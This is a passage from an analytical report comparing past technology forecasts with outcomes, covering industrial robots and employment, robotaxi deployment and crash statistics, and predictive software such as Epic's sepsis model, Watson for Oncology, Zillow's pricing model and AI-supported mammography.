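That is a large effect for one kind of machine, and it came from a later period than most of the 1980s forecasts covered. It has no realization ratio because those forecasts predicted numbers of robots and jobs, not productivity. The estimate also depends on the assumption that industries with many replaceable tasks would otherwise have grown like the rest. Graetz and Michaels found that the gain from each additional robot shrank as an industry installed more.

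Graetz and Michaels report that the average price of robots in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, and by much more after adjusting for quality. In 1999, UN statisticians noted the same trend and argued that falling prices relative to wages made existing robots more profitable and would make new uses affordable.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 722 local labor markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007, some with industries that adopted robots quickly and others with industries that did not. To separate the effect of robots from other American events, the study used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%. About 400,000 jobs were lost to robots by 2007, or 3.3 for each robot.

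Studies of individual companies seem to show the opposite. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised output by 20% to 25% within four years and employed about 10% more people. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that employment also grew at French companies that adopted robots. But the adopters grew partly by taking business from competitors, and total employment fell in industries where robots spread further. A company's own records therefore overstate the gain to society, because they leave out its rivals' losses.

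The effect of robots on employment is still disputed. Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect on total employment across their 17 countries, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that new service jobs in Germany offset the losses in manufacturing. Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate of 400,000 lost jobs is also less certain than their local results, because they had to model how cheaper goods from one region help buyers in another.

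### Where the robots went

Worldwide sales of robots peaked in 1990 at about 81,000 and then fell to about 54,000 in 1993, mostly because Japan bought fewer. In 1994 Japanese factories took as many as 20,000 robots out of service. The UN report projected that the world stock would grow only from 720,000 in 1998 to 800,000 in 2002.

By the end of 2024 the world stock of industrial robots was about 4.66 million. China had 2,027,200 and the United States 393,700, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2025). The American stock was more than two and a half times what Engelberger had expected for 1990. Chinese factories installed 295,000 robots in 2024 alone, nearly double the entire American stock he had forecast. The forecasts for 1990 were much too high, but their failure did not mean that robots would never spread.

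### Forecasts of lost and created jobs

People overestimated both the harm and the benefits of robots, since both depended on how many robots companies would buy. Pat Choate warned that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and a similar number of service workers would probably lose their existing jobs, many of them in the mid to late 1980s. This estimate included jobs lost to foreign production as well as to robots. US manufacturing employment fell by roughly two million from all causes between 1979 and 1990.

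Forecasts of new jobs were just as far off. Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, and Newsweek printed a forecast of 800,000 jobs in making robots. The Hunts replied that 1.5 million technicians would mean ten for every robot in even the highest forecast. It would have meant forty for each of the 37,000 robots actually installed. The Commerce Department counted 1,345 employees in the American robot industry in 1989, about one for every 600 jobs in the forecast Newsweek printed.

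The Hunts' forecast was again the most careful. They expected robots to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990, because one robot replaced one worker on each shift and most would run two shifts. At that rate, 37,000 robots replaced about 74,000 workers, so their job forecast was too high by the same proportion as their forecast of the number of robots. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 3.3 jobs per robot would put the loss at about 122,000, which is within the Hunts' range. The Hunts counted tasks that robots took over, while Acemoglu and Restrepo counted the net loss across the economy, including jobs at local shops that lost customers. The Hunts may have expected too many robots but too few job losses per robot.

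Ayres and Miller thought it conceivable that by 2025 robots would replace almost all of the eight million operators in manufacturing. At two jobs lost per robot, the American robot stock in 2024 accounts for about 790,000 jobs, and at 3.3 for 1.3 million, which is between a tenth and a sixth of the eight million.

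## Self-driving vehicles and rare situations on the road

Forecasters mostly overestimated how many industrial robots there would be. Those who predicted self-driving cars also promised launch dates, and usually missed them by years. The vehicles closest to those promises are at Level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation, which means their software does all the driving without supervision, but only in certain places and conditions. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs the largest such service in the United States. The Full Self-Driving software that Tesla sells to car owners still needs a driver to watch the road.

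### Forecasts from 2012 to 2019

Company executives made the boldest forecasts. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a driverless ride service in 2021. Waymo said in 2018 that it would have up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised a million robotaxis by 2020.

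Forecasts of money and lives saved were for later dates. In *Ten Ways Autonomous Driving Could Redefine the Automotive World*, written for the consultancy McKinsey, Bertoncello and Wee (2015) estimated that by mid-century the technology could cut crashes by up to 90%, saving about $190 billion a year in the United States. The US Department of Transportation said in 2016 that the arrival of automated vehicles made it increasingly likely that road deaths could end within 30 years.

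Few people published cautious forecasts with dates. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) reviews a list of predictions that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made five years earlier to temper what he saw as irrational exuberance.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | Ordinary people use self-driving cars by 2017 | Three years late, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
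| Bertoncello and Wee, 2015 | Up to 90% fewer crashes and $190 billion a year saved by mid-century | Not yet due |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless ride service in 2021 | Never launched; Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, in 2022 after spending $3.6 billion |
| Department of Transportation, 2016 | No road deaths by about 2046 | Not yet due; deaths rose from about 37,800 in 2016 to about 39,000 in 2024 |
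| Musk, 2016 | A hands-free Tesla drive across the country by the end of 2017 | Tesla had not done it by the end of 2025 |
| Waymo, 2018 | 20,000 Jaguars and a million trips a day by about 2022 | About 4,500 cars of all types and at least 71,000 trips a day, four years after the deadline |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxi that goes anywhere in its area of a major US city before 2032 | Too pessimistic; Waymo offered this in more than ten cities by July 2026 |
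| Musk, 2019 | A million robotaxis by 2020 | None by January 2023, according to Brooks |

These forecasts are well known, so the list probably makes the record look worse than it was. Waymo's case is the most useful because the company did build the service it promised. Four years after the deadline, its realization ratio was about 0.07 for trips and 0.22 for cars.

The 2032 forecast looks wrong, though Brooks could object that it is still open because Waymo's cars get help from remote staff. Brooks does not count a car as driverless if someone operates it from a distance, but in normal service Waymo's staff advise the cars rather than steer them. Brooks also drew the wrong lesson in 2023, expecting progress to be even slower than the 2018 list had assumed.

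### Why the last failures take the longest to fix

A car can learn ordinary driving fairly quickly, but its safety depends on how it handles rare situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source Level 4 system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a University of Michigan track. It showed only 6 of 14 basic skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

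An invented example shows why closing such a gap takes so long. Suppose a car handles everything correctly except for 30 kinds of rare situation. Ten of them each come up once in a million miles, ten once in 10 million, and ten once in 100 million. At first the car fails about every 90,000 miles. To have a 95% chance of meeting any particular situation, the fleet must drive about three times the average distance between its occurrences. The result is a series of increasingly expensive steps:

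- After about 3 million miles, engineers have met nearly all of the first ten situations. Fixing them leaves one failure every 900,000 miles.
- After about 30 million miles they can fix the next ten, which leaves one failure every 10 million miles.
- Fixing the last ten takes about 300 million miles.

Each tenfold improvement therefore needs ten times as much driving. Simulators shorten the process because engineers can replay a rare scene with thousands of variations, but somebody has to think of the scene first. The example also assumes that every fix works the first time.

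The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove that a car is safe. If a fleet's death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that its rate is below one death per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 300 million miles without a death. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

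A single death raises the required distance to about 474 million miles, even if the self-driving car was not at fault. Waymo was already involved in such a death in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, that a self-driving fleet about as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%. That would take 28 years at Waymo's pace in November 2026. Researchers therefore compare injuries and airbag deployments, which are much more common than deaths.

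### Waymo and its competitors in late 2026

Waymo gave 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure* (2026). The company has not announced a higher number since. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had promised a million a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. FutureSearch put the fleet at 4,488 cars, driving 6 million miles a week, in late November. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) gave a central estimate of 650,000 weekly rides by the company's next results, with about a 1-in-14 chance of a million. The service had reached 15 US cities.

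In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider, up from 41.1% in the second, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. Its remote staff helped about five times per 1,000 miles whether or not the car was empty, so part of the cost of running the service grows with miles driven rather than with fares.

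Waymo's problems on freeways show how hard it is to fix for good the way self-driving cars handle a rare situation. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, then stopped them the following May after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix and resumed in late July. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 on November 5, 2026. A day later, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways from November 11, calling the cars an imminent hazard, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said nobody was hurt on US 101. Its cars also kept illegally passing stopped school buses after a December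 2025 recall meant to end the problem.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was once Waymo's closest rival. Brooks took three of its driverless rides in San Francisco in May 2022, shortly before Cruise began charging for them. The cars avoided busy streets and left turns across traffic, so the trips took twice as long as with a human driver. Cruise had about 32 cars in service and was losing $5 million a day. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person. Cruise withdrew its fleet, and federal regulators later fined it $1.5 million for withholding information about the crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

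Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car. Musk expected 500 cars there by the end of the year, but *Tesla's Big Robotaxi Promises Fall Flat As 2025 Comes To A Close* (Stumpf, 2025) reports that about three dozen were running. In 2026 FutureSearch counted 25 Teslas operating without a monitor in three Texas cities. The largest competitor, the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go, was giving about 250,000 rides a week across 22 cities. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in China.

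Self-driving vehicles have not yet made much money. FutureSearch estimated Waymo's revenue from rides at about $130 million a quarter. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, though that figure also includes other businesses.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo has done much better on safety than on meeting its target dates. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and two other Waymo researchers, compares 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the same places at the same hours and on the same days of the week. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 86% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that the cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than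 human drivers would have had, and that 189 of the avoided crashes would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities. The paper was still a preprint in July 2026.

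The table sets their results beside Waymo's latest figures, which run to June 2026.

| Crash type | Waymo: injury crashes, 271 million miles | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes, 50 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| At intersections (for Teoh and colleagues, side and angle crashes) | 96% fewer | 61% fewer |
| Front to rear | 48% fewer | 70% fewer |
| One vehicle only | 97% fewer | 85% fewer |
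| With a pedestrian | 93% fewer | 76% fewer (1 crash) |
| With a cyclist | 86% fewer | 19% more (3 crashes) |
| With a motorcyclist | 82% fewer | 60% fewer (1 crash) |

The numbers for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in the right-hand column are too small to draw much from. The larger groups consistently show that Waymo's cars rarely run off the road or cause a collision at a junction. In most of the remaining crashes, somebody else hits the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into other cars, although with so few crashes the true difference could be close to zero. This finding does not support critics' suggestion that driverless cars invite such crashes by braking abruptly.

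Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about which crashes to count. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Against recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

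One reasonable objection to these comparisons is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of driverless crashes in a sample of 167 involved an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Applying the difference between 28% and 44% to Waymo's own figures would lower its 82% reduction in injury crashes to roughly 72%. Empty cars don't affect the finding that Waymos crash less often.

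The human benchmark also depends on how it is adjusted. Waymo raises it to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction the reduction would be about 74%, and with both corrections it would be about 59%. Scanlon and colleagues matched the benchmark to the times of day when Waymo drives, which is fair because many of its trips are late at night. People driving at those places and times would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average local driver, so Waymo's advantage is smaller against the average driver than against the people it replaces.

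The results also exclude freeways, where Waymo has had its most recent trouble. They cover only Waymo, because no other operator publishes enough mileage, so they can't show whether a Tesla or Zoox robotaxi is safe.

People also disagree about how safe self-driving cars should have to be. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) called "safer than humans" an unlivable standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than humans does not make a car safe, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association of state highway safety offices complained instead that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record.

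### From the gain per mile to the total gain

Bertoncello and Wee forecast up to 90% fewer crashes. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is about nine-tenths of that, and the 59% reduction that remains after both corrections is about two-thirds. Few forecasts in this report have come this close to the actual effect per use.

The total benefit also depends on how many miles the cars drive. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Waymo's cars drive 6 million miles a week, or about 312 million a year, which is roughly one mile in every 10,000. The other American operators are too small to change the figure much. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes so far, while the country has more than 1.6 million a year. So the gain per mile is near the forecast, but the national gain so far is about a ten-thousandth of the forecast gain.

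Driverless cars may also add traffic. If Waymo's trips replaced trips in private cars, the empty miles between passengers would be extra. With 47.9% of miles empty, 82% fewer injury crashes per mile driven becomes about 66% fewer per mile with a passenger. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reverse the safety benefit. On Waymo's figures, that would take more than five driverless miles for every human-driven mile replaced, which seems unlikely. But the extra traffic would delay other drivers, and none of the crash comparisons include that delay.

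### RAND's case for early deployment

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND report, argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, under many assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Allowing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in every case they tried, and in some cases it saved at least half a million more. Early sales save a few lives at once and let the cars spread and improve sooner.

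The argument depends heavily on how quickly people adopt the cars. If driverless cars did half of all American driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. At Waymo's present share of driving, cars that much safer would prevent about one death every three years. Starting early therefore saves many lives only if it leads to heavy use sooner.

Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in 2024, and by November 2026 its annual rate was about eight times as high. If its miles doubled every year, it would take about ten years to reach a tenth of American driving. If they grew by 50% a year, as Waymo's California rides did between September 2025 and September 2026, it would take about 17 years. These estimates assume steady growth, but Waymo's reported rides have been flat since March.

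Safety also affects adoption, and this is the weakest point in the case for starting when self-driving cars are only 10% safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a Cruise crash in 2023 and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to shut down both companies' programs. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet as large as Waymo's that was only 10% safer would have about six fatal crashes a year, and the public would probably not let it keep growing. Waymo has grown, but it launched with a much better safety record.

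The choice RAND described also differs from the one regulators faced. The United States has no federal test that a driverless car must pass before entering service, and Arizona let Waymo start without one. Ford, Tesla and most of the others missed their launch dates because their cars could not drive safely enough without a human driver, or because the business cost too much. Looser rules would not have brought those cars sooner.

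## Early machine learning from test data to daily use

Waymo's cars come close to the forecast gain per mile, but there are few of them. Predictive software, by contrast, spreads fast because a vendor can switch on a program in hundreds of hospitals without building anything. Most of its shortfall against forecasts is in the effect per use.

Developers of these programs collect past cases whose outcomes they know, fit a model that turns each record into a score, and check the scores on cases they held back. The vendor's forecast usually rests on that check, and the gain can shrink afterwards in several ways:

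- The new patients or customers differ from those in the records.
- The records contain traces of the answer that won't exist yet when someone needs the prediction.
- Staff receive so many false alarms that they stop responding.
- The prediction is right, but nobody acts differently because of it.

External validation means testing a model on people or sites other than those it was developed on. It can expose the first problem, and the second if the testers pay attention to timing. Only a study of the model in use can measure the other two.

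### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, sells a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

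Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their hospitals and measured an AUROC of 0.63. A useless model scores 0.5, so the fair comparison is between the margins above 0.5. Epic's figures imply a margin of 0.26 to 0.33, and Michigan found 0.13, which gives a realization ratio of 0.39 to 0.50.

Much of the difference came from how Epic defined a case. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score partly reflected doctors' existing suspicions of infection.

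A second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, measured this leak by excluding later scores. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than chance, for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, which is when a warning would have helped most.

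Results also varied from hospital to hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests that ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, and University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Some models lose less. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of Epic's model for predicting readmissions and found 0.70, compared with Epic's 0.73.

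According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had set the alert threshold low, and pointed to another study that linked the system to lower mortality. The threshold affects the number of false alarms, but it can't explain the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and it is much more accurate. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own patients. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures. It was only slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion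 of sepsis. So hospitals eventually got roughly the accuracy that Epic had reported for the first version. In August 2025, more than 100 health organizations were still using that first version.

### Why a good score still produces false alarms

AUROC does not reflect how rare a condition is, but rarity heavily affects the share of alerts that are false. At MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, the second version had an AUROC of 0.92, the best of the four. Its alerts caught 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the other patients. The table applies these figures to 10,000 visits, first at MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8% and then at ten times that rate.

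| Per 10,000 visits | Sepsis in 1.8% | Sepsis in 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 180 | 1,800 |
| Correct alerts (60% of them) | 108 | 1,080 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,820 | 8,200 |
| False alerts (4% of them) | 393 | 328 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 22% | 77% |

Wong and colleagues measured 20% at MetroHealth, and the small difference is due to rounding. The AUROC at Oregon Health & Science University was lower, at 0.85, but 26% of alerts there were correct because 6.4% of patients had sepsis.

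The first version did far worse. It produced alerts in 6,971 (18%) of the 38,455 Michigan stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Doctors had given timely antibiotics in most of those 843 anyway, leaving 183 in which the alert could have led to earlier treatment. Staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find one of those 183.

People who receive that many false alarms learn to dismiss them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug-safety alerts. But the response to an alert can matter more than the score behind it. In 2019 MetroHealth's emergency department ran a randomized trial with 598 patients in which a sepsis alert went to a pharmacist as well as the treating staff. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent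 more days alive and out of hospital. MetroHealth was probably still using the first Epic model, so even a weak model may help if somebody has the job of acting on its alerts, though one small trial isn't enough to establish this.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked possible treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM's *ASCO 2017* (2017), a press release for a cancer conference, reported that Watson's recommendations had matched those of specialists in "up to 96% of cases". The 96% came from 112 lung-cancer cases at one hospital in Bangalore, according to Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*. IBM's release also reported 81% agreement for colon cancer in Bangalore and 73% for high-risk colon cancer at Gil Medical Centre in South Korea.

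Doctors at Gil then published a larger study, *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology, a Cognitive Computing Decision Support System* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018). It compared Watson's output with the treatment that 656 colon-cancer patients had received and found agreement in 48.9% of cases.

Comparing 96% with 48.9% exaggerates the shortfall, because the two figures cover different cancers and probably count agreement differently. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and the 48.9% counts only the first group. Including those "for consideration" raises the Korean figure to 65.8%. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies and found 52.7% agreement by the strict count and 81.5% by the looser one. The fairest comparison is therefore for colon cancer, where agreement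 was 81% in Bangalore and 65.8% in Korea. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) groups Watson with the Epic model as cases where outside tests could not reproduce company figures, but also notes the problem of definitions.

The rest of the gap came mostly from differences between patients and health systems. Agreement was 63.8% for Korean patients under 70 but only 20.2% for older ones, and Korean insurance did not pay for some of the drugs. Watson's recommendations reflected the preferences of doctors at a single New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who had trained it.

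Agreement was also the wrong thing to measure, because if Watson always matched the doctors' plan, it would never change a treatment and would have almost no benefit. Disagreement helps a patient only when Watson is right, and IBM had not published a study of how the system affected patients when the news site STAT investigated it in 2017. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the Scientific American version of the investigation, includes an account from an oncologist in Florida, who said that Watson's background articles gave more confidence in a choice but that it gave no advice the team didn't already have. The blind grading of MYCIN's prescriptions had been a harder test than measuring agreement.

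Like the old expert systems, Watson was also hard to keep up to date. The doctor who led its training called updating it "a struggle", since treatment guidelines for advanced lung cancer had recently changed within a week. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, and those that did not connect Watson to their records had staff type in the cases. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $60 million on a separate Watson project before shelving it.

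Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021) reports that Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recalled advising IBM to start with narrow tasks, such as predicting a patient's reaction to one drug. IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health business, which had about $1 billion in annual revenue but reportedly made no profit, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022).

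### Zillow's home buying

The property website Zillow used its price estimates to buy houses, planning to make light repairs and resell them. In early 2019 it forecast that this business could bring in $20 billion a year within three to five years. Revenue reached about $6 billion in 2021, a realization ratio of 0.3, but the business lost roughly $880 million that year. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing the business and cutting a quarter of its staff.

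A pricing model that is accurate on average can still lose money because sellers decide which offers to accept. Suppose Zillow values 100 houses, each worth $400,000, and its estimates are $20,000 too high for half of them and $20,000 too low for the other half. The average error is zero. But owners who know what their houses are worth will mostly accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. If they all do, Zillow buys 50 houses and overpays by $20,000 for each. Testing the model on past sales doesn't reveal this problem, because the sellers in those records weren't choosing whether to accept the model's price.

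The model was only part of the cause. Zillow had also raised its offers in 2021 to buy more houses. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, so it was holding a large stock when price growth slowed.

### Computer-aided mammography and the MASAI trial

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to look at again. US regulators approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, soon began paying extra for its use. In a 2001 study of 12,860 screenings by Freer and Ulissey, CAD raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49, a 19.5% gain based on eight additional cancers. By 2008, about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms involved CAD.

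Most clinics had already bought computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms before the large studies of it came out. Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, with no clear gain in cancers found. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings with or without CAD. By then, insurers and patients were paying an estimated $400 million a year for it.

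Newer systems, which learn from very many images, have done much better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent most low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and the others to two, and it marked suspicious areas. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the trial's main earlier results. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading.

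Those results left open whether the extra cancers mattered, since some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer, but the data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

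AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If both estimates are right, roughly one in seven of the extra detections prevented an interval cancer during the trial's follow-up. The rest were cancers that a later screening would have caught or that might never have caused harm. Earlier detection may still save lives, but the trial has not yet shown an effect on deaths.

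The labor savings may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Most American clinics have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to cut. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI reading mammograms without a radiologist and found an average AUROC of 0.89, but estimated that the AUROC at a new site could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

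### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton expected the systems to outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, meaning by November 2021 or November 2026.

The forecast was partly right about accuracy, at least for narrow tasks such as screening mammograms. The advice about training was wrong. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US radiology programs offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his 2016 remark had been too broad, and that he had been wrong about timing but not direction.

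Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, according to one study that Mousa cites. They spend the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors and performing procedures. Cheaper or faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. Even in MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, and the trial's lead author said in AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) that the results do not support replacing radiologists.

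Radiology training takes about five years after medical school, so if American programs had followed the advice and stopped admitting people in 2016, the country would have had about 5,000 fewer new radiologists by 2026.

### Systems that paid off quietly

Some predictive systems produced large gains without attracting much attention. Two Netflix executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, estimated in 2015 that the company's recommendations and personalization saved it more than $1 billion a year by keeping subscribers from leaving. Google reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool one of its data centers by up to 40%, which it measured by switching the system on and off. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion from check fraud in the 2024 fiscal year.

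All of these estimates come from the organizations that gained, and the Treasury's doesn't show what investigators would have recovered without the software. But the gains are plausible because these tasks avoid most of the problems that hurt the Epic model and Watson. A bank usually learns within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, so it can keep retraining the model on its own customers' data. The software can also block a payment or choose a film without waiting for a busy person to respond.

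Successes like these are easy to miss because a company with a better fraud model than its rivals has little reason to publish the details. By contrast, academics test hospital models, and a failed business has to report its losses to shareholders. Netflix's estimate for a single year exceeds Zillow's 2021 loss, so adding one such success to the four cases can change the total considerably.

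## Gains that arrive late

A realization ratio depends on when it is measured. American factories reached the Hunts' lowest forecast for robots about four years late, and Epic's second sepsis model reached roughly the accuracy the company had reported for the first. Other gains that seem to be missing may also arrive late. Economists who take this view usually start with the example of the electric motor, which took about forty years to transform American factories.

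### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David compared the electric motor with the computer in 1990, and returned to the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1881, but at the end of the 1880s electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of the power driving factory machinery.

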